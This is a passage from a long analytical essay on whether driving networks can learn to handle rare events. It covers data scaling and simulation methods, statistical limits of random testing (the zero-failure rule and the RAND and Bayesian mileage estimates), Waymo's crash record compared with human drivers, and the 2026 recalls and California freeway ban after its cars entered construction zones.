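Variety also mattered more than volume when researchers collected data from scratch. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) studied robots that learn household tasks from human demonstrations, and varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations separately. The robots' performance in new places with new objects kept improving as the researchers added places and objects, but levelled off after about 50 demonstrations for each pairing of a place with an object. With 32 pairings, the robots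 succeeded about 90% of the time on each of four tasks, including pouring water and folding towels. Four people gathered all the data for two of the tasks in one afternoon.

That afternoon was enough only because the robots' vision came from DINOv2, which had already learned from a very large collection of images. When the researchers started the vision network from random weights, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03. A success rate of 90% would also be useless for driving, and higher reliability requires much more data. The researchers' fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 for positioning a computer mouse would take 1,191 pairings, about 37 times the number that gave a score of 0.93.

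Data can be selected only from events that the fleet has encountered and that something has flagged as interesting. If a network overlooks a baby in the road and its confidence stays high, the driver's reaction may be the only sign of the error, and driverless taxis don't provide that signal.

### Rendered scenes and traffic that reacts

Simulation lets engineers create an event instead of waiting for it to happen. A graphics program can show a baby in the road in any light and label every pixel correctly, because it generated the image. Yuille and Liu thought that, if the images were realistic enough, simulation was a promising way to vary factors such as viewpoint and material, and to produce conditions known to confuse vision systems, such as shiny surfaces.

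The simplest approach is to choose the value of every factor at random. This breaks accidental links, like the one between giraffes and trees in the early captioning datasets. It also covers pairs of values well, even when there are as many as 10³⁹ possible images. In a billion random images from Yuille and Liu's 13-parameter program, any particular pair of values for two parameters would appear about 1,000 times and any particular triple about once, but the images would contain at most one in a thousand of the possible settings for a group of four parameters.

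A driving simulator must also show the consequences of the car's actions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replaying recorded data, or *open-loop* simulation, to stepping into a video in which the surrounding traffic does not react to the car. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the vehicle behind may drive through it. In *closed-loop* simulation, the other traffic reacts. The network can then practise recovering from its own small errors, which put the car in positions that logs of good driving rarely contain.

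*World Engine* combines selection with closed-loop simulation:

1. Engineers train a network to imitate the driving in real logs.
2. They run it through those logs in a simple simulator and flag every scene in which its planned path would hit something or leave the road.
3. They rebuild each flagged scene in three dimensions from the original camera and lidar data, keeping moving objects separate from the background so that the program can reposition them.
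4. A second network generates new behaviour for the other traffic, such as a car cutting in more aggressively. One event can yield hundreds of variations.
5. The driving network practises in these scenes by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards for safety, comfort and progress. Engineers mix in ordinary logs and penalise large departures from the original behaviour, so that the network does not forget how to drive normally.

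On the public driving logs, this procedure improved performance in rare, dangerous scenes much more than doubling the original training data did. The researchers then applied it to a commercial system trained on more than 80,000 hours of real driving. It reduced the collision rate by up to 45.5% in a test on over 10,000 simulated scenarios.

This is strong evidence that a few rare events can help training a lot, but nearly all of it comes from simulation. The road test covered 200 kilometres without a *disengagement*, when the human has to take over. Many commuters drive that far in a week without incident, so the test was much too short to measure any improvement in handling real rare events.

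### How a learned simulator produces a new scene

Scenes rebuilt from recordings start to break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route. A *world model* avoids this by generating each moment of sensor data with a neural network. Waymo (2026) announced such a simulator, the Waymo World Model, in February. One of its demonstrations is an encounter with an elephant, which the company can produce without ever having recorded one:

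1. Google DeepMind, Waymo's sister company, trains a general world model called Genie 3 on a very large and varied collection of videos. The model learns how many things look and move, including things that Waymo's cars have never met.
2. Waymo trains the model further so that it produces the data that the car's own cameras and lidar would record.
3. An engineer specifies the scene by typing a description, by arranging the road and other traffic, or by supplying a real recording to start from. Ordinary dashcam footage will do.
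4. The model generates the sensor data, the driving software chooses an action, and the model generates the next moment to match. The cycle repeats until the scene ends.

The world model learns about elephants from general videos and about lidar from further training, and combining them again requires compositional generalisation, this time in the simulator. The doubts about whether a driving network can handle an elephant on a road therefore apply equally to whether a world model can depict one correctly.

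Waymo said in February that its software had driven billions of miles in virtual worlds. In August it said "tens of billions", without making clear whether this was a weekly amount or a total. Either way, the figure is far larger than its 200 million real miles, but miles are a poor measure of variety, since a billion of them could be slight variations on a few thousand scenes. Waymo's announcement of the World Model shows a tornado, a flooded street and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus, but includes no measurement of how much such scenes improved the company's driving.

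### The gap between simulation and reality

A simulator varies only the factors that a person or a dataset has put into it. *World Engine* can change how the traffic in a recorded scene behaves, but it starts every scenario from a real log. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which has built a world model called OmniDreams, describes simulators based on reconstruction as "fundamentally constrained by their initial captured data". World models can generate a wider range of scenes, but somebody still has to think of asking for an unusual one, such as a scene with an elephant.

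One reply is that a car does not need a separate response to every strange object. It should brake for or steer around an elephant, a fallen wardrobe and a huge tumbleweed in much the same way, so training on some of them may prepare it for the rest. This is plausible for large solid obstacles, but less so when the right response depends on what the object is, as with an empty cardboard box and a concrete block of the same size.

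World models also learn from finite data. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) warns that virtual data needs careful calibration so that it doesn't drift from real traffic behaviour. A world model trained mainly on careful driving, for example, has little crash data and may generate a harmless outcome for a reckless manoeuvre. A driving network trained on that outcome would learn that the manoeuvre is safe. General video adds information that driving logs lack, but it cannot show how a particular lidar responds to an unusual object such as an elephant.

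Engineers can measure realism by comparing simulated events with real ones. Raquel Urtasun, who heads the self-driving truck company Waabi, reported a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator in *Simulator realism* (2025) and called realism the industry's new safety standard. But a direct comparison requires a recording of the real event, so the evidence is weakest for the scenes that engineers most need to simulate. Small differences from real data can also matter. For example, CLIP learned from Qu and Xie's pasted photographs to handle pasting rather than unusual pairings.

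Even with a perfect simulator, engineers would have to decide what to simulate. Yuille and Liu pointed out that a program that can generate every real-world image "does not solve the issue of how to train and test models". Tens of billions of miles are still a negligible sample of what such a program could produce. *World Engine* partly addresses this by using the network's own failures to select training scenarios. This works for failures that occur in the logs or close to them, but it gives no guidance about failures that depend on coincidences absent from both the logs and their variations.

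Premise 2 is therefore a weaker obstacle for known dangers than for unknown ones. If a company discovers that its cars fail to detect babies in the road, it can generate thousands of examples without endangering anyone, but it cannot do this for a danger that its cars have never encountered and its engineers have never imagined.

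## What randomly drawn tests can show about rare failures

Random testing can expose a danger that no engineer has imagined, because the inputs are chosen by chance. This seems to be an advantage over selection and simulation. Contrary to premise 4 of the numbered argument, tests on sampled inputs can reveal much about average-case error on the rest. The open question is how rare a failure can be before random testing becomes impractical.

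### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that a network fails on a random input with probability p, and that testers draw n inputs independently. The chance that it passes every test is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A network that fails on 1% of inputs has a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%, of passing 300 tests. If a network does pass all 300, either its failure rate is below about 1% or it had the kind of luck that occurs less than one time in twenty. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives the general rule. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the testers can say with 95% confidence that

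p < 3/n

A single failure among the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have at most a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure. It does not mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being below the bound, though it is easy to misread that way. If companies submitted only systems with failure rates above the bound, for example, every system that passed would also be above it.

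The rule is the PAC bound applied to a single hypothesis, so it also does not depend on the number of possible inputs. A learner choosing among all million-bit hypotheses needs 69 million examples to guarantee an error rate of at most 1%, while a tester examining one finished network needs 300. Those 300 are no longer enough if developers use the test results to choose or adjust the network, because they are then choosing among several hypotheses again.

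Random testing is impractical because the failures that matter are rare. Yuille and Liu attribute the problem to the combinatorially large set of images, but the size of that set is not the cause.

### How a good average hides a fatal rule

Shu, Liu, Yuille and colleagues (2020) give a more extreme version of the baby example in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*. Their test set contains a million ordinary road images and one with a baby in front of the car, so a program that always keeps driving gets 99.9999% of the answers right.

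If babies are that rare in the source of the images, testers must draw about 3 million images to have a 95% chance of including at least one baby. To show that a network misses fewer than 1% of babies, they need about 300 images of babies, which means checking about 300 million random images, almost all of them without a baby.

Part of the trouble is that errors are measured per image. At 30 images a second, a million images is about nine hours of driving, so with these invented frequencies the program would run over a baby roughly once a day. Counting deaths per mile would reveal the problem almost immediately. A death rate is also an average, but it weights errors by the harm they do.

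A fatal rule whose trigger occurs once in a billion miles will not show up in a fleet's death rate until the fleet has driven about that far. A car that halved the total number of road deaths might also still hit every child who sat down in the road, and the death rate alone would not show that pattern. Whether people should accept such a car depends on premise 5, which is a value judgement that no test can settle.

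### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation sets the best-known target for rare failures, fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this target is not unreasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about nine hours a day for 30 years, would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

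Under the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this rate takes 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut that to 340 years. The official requirement excluded software faults because, according to the certification guidelines, no method could estimate their probability with enough confidence. Regulators instead asked for good practice and thorough documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini considered far short of the assurance needed.

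In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined the possible shortcuts. Both papers are about programs that people write line by line. But most of their arguments depend only on whether a program's answers are right or wrong, so those arguments apply equally to a neural network.

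One shortcut is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with data from six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They extended each program's trend to the reliability a flight control system would need, and calculated that just finding the last fault that had to be repaired would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because common faults appear first, leaving the rare ones behind. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, so software written by hand evidently has a long tail of rare faults too.

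Another shortcut is redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others for every version, and two networks trained on the same photographs could easily fail on the same inputs for that reason.

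Testers would also need very long tests to establish that the versions fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, even if the versions run for 100 years without failing together, joint failures might still occur once in 10 million hours, hundreds of times more often than independence would imply.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely and that testers can check quickly. If inputs arrive once a month in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing can cover more than a million years of use. An emergency shutdown system might come close to this, but a car's vision system does not, because it processes many images a second.

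Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a probability of

t / (t + s)

of running for another s hours without failing. There is thus an even chance that it will last as long again. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of a further billion is about one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers did build a system this reliable, they would not know it until the system had been in use for a very long time. They reviewed the argument in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) and found that it still held, but they objected to readers who had taken from it a fixed numerical limit for all software. What testers can show depends on the system and on the evidence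 they can collect about it.

### Matching human drivers

Road safety is a much easier target. Drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or one death in about 3.7 million hours at 25 miles per hour. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the research institute RAND, calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety against this benchmark.

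Under the zero-failure rule, test cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to pass. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover this, and that is the most favourable case because it assumes no deaths. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would be expected to cause three deaths over that distance, so it would pass only one time in twenty. Even a car ten times safer would fail about one time in four.

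Estimating the death rate takes much longer than bounding it. The chance variation in a count of x deaths is about √x, so the relative error shrinks only as 1/√x. To get within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence, researchers must observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

Showing an improvement is harder still, because the gap between the car's rate λ and the human rate H must stand out from the chance variation. For 95% confidence, and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, the distance is

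n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

The gap is squared, so the distance rises steeply as the two rates approach each other. A car that causes 20% fewer deaths than people do needs 11 billion miles, and one that causes 5% fewer needs 215 billion. Commoner events need much less driving:

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
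| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Crash counts can therefore give an early indication of safety, but they are an imperfect guide to deaths because fatal crashes may happen in different situations from minor ones.

In *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), the driving safety consultant Young disputed estimates that testing would take billions of miles, and criticised RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for basing them on the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Young's method gave millions of miles for fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China, but 1.9 billion for Sweden, where human drivers already cause very few fatal crashes. The criticism does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which does not rely on the bell curve. The Swedish result shows that the distance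 required depends heavily on the human benchmark, which also changes over time. The American death rate, for example, was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars, and Waymo's 200 million or so autonomous miles approach the smallest of the RAND mileage figures for deaths. But companies accumulate such distances by carrying the public, so the evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release the cars.

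### Adding what engineers already know

The RAND calculation uses only the car's mileage, but companies know more than that about a car before they send it out. Bayesian inference can include this earlier evidence in a *prior*, a distribution showing how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test. It then updates the prior with the test results. When failures are rare, the shape of the prior strongly affects the answer, and engineers can seldom justify a complete distribution.

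Zhao and colleagues use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires only the beliefs that engineers can defend. In the main example, the engineers are 90% sure that their car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. They also accept that no car can cause fewer than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres burst and engines fail. The result is the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with these beliefs would give.

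If the car causes no deaths, the most pessimistic prior has only two points. It puts a probability of θ = 90% on a death rate exactly at the engineers' goal, ε, and the other 10% just above the rate p that they want to rule out. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car meets the standard are

[θ / (1 − θ)] × e^((p − ε)n)

If the engineers start out 90% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the odds are 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double them. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the engineers start only 10% sure, the odds are 1 to 9 and the distance rises to 476 million miles.

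*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes from this approach that high prior confidence could reduce testing to a feasible level. Under the formula, however, the 69 million miles only raise confidence from 90% to 95%, so most of the assurance comes from whatever justified the initial 90%. Engineers who began 95% sure would not have to drive at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from a simple backup system that uses no machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by established methods.

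A single death also raises the distance needed to match human drivers, by the same method, from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because the pessimistic reading is now that the engineers' 90% belief referred to an almost perfect car, and the death is strong evidence against that. Even if the car never causes a death, no amount of driving lets the method show that it is safer than the engineers' original goal. One of the method's developers wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list in December 2025, that strong claims remain hard to prove and still depend heavily on confidence gained before the driving starts.

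### What the calculations take for granted

All these figures assume that the test resembles future use. Suppose a car fails 100 times as often per mile in snow as on clear roads, and snow covers 0.1% of the test miles but 5% of the miles customers drive. Its failure rate in use will be more than five times its rate in the test. Testers can correct for a known difference by giving snowy miles more weight, but they cannot draw a random sample of next year's roads. Simulation has the same problem. Waymo's tens of billions of virtual miles exceed most of the RAND figures, but applying the zero-failure rule to them would bound the death rate only inside the simulator. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that as computers make long tests easier to run, the main doubt shifts from the test's length to whether the test equipment can be trusted.

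The trials must also be independent. If the million ordinary images in the baby example all came from one nine-hour drive in one city, they would provide little evidence about other cities. Cars in a fleet share their surroundings as well as their software. If a power cut darkens the traffic lights across a city, a thousand cars face the same new problem at once, which is closer to one trial than to a thousand.

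The system must also stay the same, which few driving networks do for long. Zhao and colleagues consider a version A that has driven 69 million miles without a death and is replaced by a version B. If the engineers are certain that B is no worse than A, A's whole record counts for B, and B needs no further test. If they are 99% sure, B needs another 19 million miles. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, far more than A did, because A started with a strong case for its safety, while the case for B rests only on the comparison with A. The same figures apply if the same car moves to a new city. Retraining can alter a network's response to any input, so engineers have less reason for certainty than after a small repair to ordinary code. When a test exposes a fault, they face an awkward choice, because correcting it makes the car safer but also makes the earlier test miles weaker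 evidence of its safety.

A clean record of n trials shows that the failure rate is below 3/n only if testers detect every failure. If they detect only half, the bound rises to 6/n. Deaths rarely go unrecorded, but if a network overlooks a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, there may be no record of the error. People usually label the images used in tests, and if they mislabel one in 1,000, the test cannot reliably confirm an error rate of one in a million. Missing reports also distort the human benchmark. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, but an estimated total of 382. If a company logged every crash, however minor, and compared its rate with the reported human rate, its cars could look twice as dangerous as human drivers when they were equally safe.

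### Why people get a licence after a short test

Countries license people to drive after a test that is almost worthless by these standards, yet most of those drivers never kill anyone. If a candidate drives 20 miles without a serious error, the zero-failure rule shows only that such errors occur less than about once in seven miles.

The driving test works because the examiner already knows a lot about people. Americans alone drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and almost all of these drivers once passed a similar test. That record provides the strong prior that conservative Bayesian inference requires, so the examiner only has to check that the candidate is an ordinary member of this population who can control a car and knows the rules. Nobody checks whether the candidate can recognise a baby from an unusual angle, or understands that a baby matters more than a cardboard box, because people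 learn such things long before they learn to drive.

Littlewood and Strigini examined the same form of argument for software. It requires a new product to resemble earlier ones with a known record, and they found no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. Even if the similarity is granted, the record is usually short. Starting from no prior opinion, if a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, the chance that it succeeds in the next is

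(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of failing. The record of human drivers covers hundreds of millions of people.

Networks also fail in ways that people do not, as when the detector missed sofas from certain viewpoints. A network that passed the human driving test would have shown the skills that the examiner looks for, but not those the examiner takes for granted. The reasoning behind a driving licence therefore does not apply to a new network. It might begin to apply to later versions of a network with a long record, if engineers could show that the versions were alike in the ways that matter.

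When every car in a fleet runs the same network, their miles can be combined to measure that network's death rate. No single person's death rate can ever be known as precisely, because someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles, and 275 million miles would take more than 450 such lifetimes. But every car in the fleet also has the same blind spots, whereas a person's blind spots endanger only the people that person meets.

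## The safety record of driverless cars

Waymo's robotaxis are the largest driverless trial so far of whether a system trained on finite data can cope with real roads. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. But in November California banned them from its freeways because they kept driving into construction zones.

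### How Waymo compares its cars with people

The raw crash reports are not comparable. Until June 2025, operators of driverless cars had to report any physical contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, whereas people never tell the police about most minor collisions. Waymo therefore concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments, and builds its human benchmark in four steps:

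1. It takes police records of crashes, and estimates of miles driven, from the counties where its cars operate. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
2. It counts the vehicles in each crash instead of the crashes. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and Waymo's own figures include every crash in which one of its cars is involved, so counting human crashes only once would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.
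3. It raises the number of human injury crashes to allow for the 32% that, by NHTSA's estimate, the police never hear about. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.
4. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense parts of a city have higher crash rates.

Multiplying the resulting rates by 271.3 million miles gives the number of crashes to expect from human drivers. Waymo's published percentages and differences imply these counts:

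| Outcome | Expected from people | Waymo's cars | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals account for chance. If the cars averaged 8.8 serious crashes over this distance in the long run, they would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If they averaged 0.6, they would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or from 1% to 15% of the 58 expected from human drivers. The human record covers so many miles that chance variation in it hardly matters.

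The intervals do not allow for errors in the benchmark. Without the correction for unreported crashes, for example, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

The improvement also varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. A driverless car can avoid hitting the car in front, but it has less control over whether it is hit from behind.

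The overall result has changed little as the cars have driven more miles. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers found 79% fewer injury crashes over the first 56.7 million miles. The reduction was 82% in Waymo's figures to December 2025, which cover about 171 million miles, and was still 82% in the figures to March that Waymo (2026) published in June.

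### A second count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with unreported crashes in the opposite way from Waymo, leaving the human figures alone and removing trivial incidents from the driverless ones. They read descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

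That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways. Waymo's cars therefore crashed about 68% less often, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

Both studies found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but the sizes of the reductions sometimes differ. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the benchmark in the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, is 1.27. Waymo's figure includes the correction for unreported crashes and gives most weight to the busy districts where its cars drive. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, where the cars did not operate. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in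 the first comparison and about 76% fewer in the second. For crashes of all severities, the IIHS study found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco.

Fifty million miles were also too few to show how Waymo's cars compared with human drivers on the rarer types of crash. Three of the 64 crashes involved cyclists, which put Waymo's rate at 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval of 0.38 to 3.69. According to Waymo's figures to June 2026, its cars had injured cyclists in nine crashes, compared with about 65 expected for human drivers.

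### Objections to the crash figures

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, an automated-vehicle researcher at MIT, who objects that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the miles were driven by versions that no longer exist. Waymo replies that its fleet has grown so fast that recent miles make up most of the total, that safety researchers routinely pool data from different versions of a technology, and that it assesses each new release separately before using it. Its figures support the first point. Subtracting the December totals from the June ones leaves about 100 million miles, nearly all of them recent, with a reduction in injury crashes of about 82%.

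A safety record averaged over many software versions can still hide a fault in one of them. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars were passing stopped school buses. On 22 September, one car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the recall covered only the software in use between releases on 20 August and 5 November, so an update had apparently introduced the fault after Waymo's cars had driven well over 50 million driverless miles.

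Reimer's other objection is that "there is a lot of human components behind the scenes". When a car cannot interpret something, it can request help from remote staff. Waymo replies that this has always been part of the design, and that an outside audit found its practice in line with the industry's best. The crash rates fairly measure the service that the public encounters, but they are weaker evidence about the neural networks, because people help with the unusual scenes for which training data are scarcest.

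Waymo also chooses where its cars drive. None of its five areas gets much snow, and its human benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, which Waymo defends as the right way to measure its cars' effect on safety under current road conditions. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars led to 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

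A driverless car may also have nobody inside to injure, as in 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study. This explains some of the fall in injuries, but airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set them off fell by the same 82%.

Waymo supplies the mileage figures itself. Federal rules require it to report its crashes, and anyone can download that data, but no rule requires it to report miles. Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold for its true injury rate to match the human benchmark. A smaller overstatement would change the percentages but not the conclusion that its cars injure people less often than human drivers do on these streets.

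### Deaths

Waymo publishes no separate figure for fatal crashes because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. According to IIHS data, human drivers in the areas studied were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about one in the 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in the study. Waymo's cars had none, but human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have six fatal crashes.

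Waymo's cars appear to have been involved in at most three fatal crashes over that distance, since its count of three crashes with "serious injury or worse" includes deaths. Waymo includes crashes in this count regardless of who caused them, but only once it has the police report. An anonymous website, Humanoid Liability, describes one fatal crash involving an empty Waymo, in San Francisco in January 2025.

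If only one of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have done this well only about 2% of the time, so the record would be good evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly. If all three were fatal, such a fleet would have matched the record about 15% of the time, which is too often to rule out that Waymo's cars are as deadly as human drivers.

The answer also depends on the benchmark. The IIHS rate covers city streets and counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. RAND's benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers all American roads. At that rate, a fleet would average only about three deaths over Waymo's distance, and would record one or none about a fifth of the time. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million RAND requires under the zero-failure rule.

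Waymo has tried to fill the gap by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and putting its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people had caused these crashes in ordinary ways, such as speeding or inattention, so the result gives no information about mistakes that only a network would make.

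### Other operators

No other company's record allows a similar comparison. Operators must report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers its mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police involving cars from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, and ten involving cars from Zoox, but they could not calculate a crash rate for either company. The 10 million miles Tesla has announced would be enough to compare injuries, since human drivers would have had about 38 injury crashes over that distance on Waymo's benchmark. That distance would be far too short to compare deaths, even if all those miles were unsupervised.

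Cruise's history shows how much one unusual event can matter. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her. Cruise stopped driverless operation that month, and the programme never recovered.

### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in California in November 2025. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) observes that engineers had expected freeways to be the easiest roads for driverless cars because they have no crossings and normally no pedestrians.

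Waymo reported the first failures in a recall notice to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April one car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone. On 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and SFist (2026) reported that the suspension also covered Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

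In the notice, Waymo blamed software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The company recalled all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway travel, and had updated their software by 29 June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more scope to help. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and passenger trips resumed gradually from late July, as *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported at the time.

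The corrections were not enough. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes another incident the following day on Interstate 280. California Highway Patrol cars were holding back the traffic behind them, which is called a traffic break, and a Waymo tried to pass. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

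On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, changed Waymo's permit to prohibit driverless operation or testing "on all California freeways", a spokesman told Inquisitr (*Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*, 2026). The department called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said its cars had continued to enter construction zones despite the earlier corrections. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in every city, though it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It said the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. At the end of the month driverless freeway trips had not resumed, and the DMV had given no date for their return.

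### A good average and a recurring failure

The crash figures are consistent with the ban. Waymo's benchmark covers only surface streets because, the company says, it has driven too little on freeways for a separate comparison. The average is therefore good evidence about roads like those where the cars have driven most, but it provides little evidence about a freeway at night with two lanes closed.

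Adding the freeway miles would not have revealed the problem either, because a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything adds nothing to the crash count. Waymo's notice and the DMV's order together describe 16 cars entering closed areas. Even if each car had a 1% chance of killing a worker, the chance of no deaths would have been 85%.

Construction zones combine familiar parts in new ways. The cars had met cones, signs, barriers and lorries many times on city streets, but road crews arrange them differently at each site and may move them overnight. The parts also change meaning, since painted lane markings no longer show where to drive. One cause Waymo gave was that the cars wrongly prioritised between a construction zone and another hazard, which suggests an error that appears only when the two occur together. This fits the weaker version of premise 3 that survived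 the experiments on new combinations, which is that a network is less reliable when familiar parts are combined in an unfamiliar way.

The case does not prove that too little data caused the failure. Waymo has not published which part of its software failed, and a badly chosen rule for ranking hazards could have the same effect as a gap in training. Construction zones are common, but their layouts vary, so a company could collect data on thousands of them and its cars could still meet a new layout the following night. Two of Waymo's other recalls also concern scenes in which the usual behaviour is wrong. One is the recall over stopped school buses, and the other, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road.

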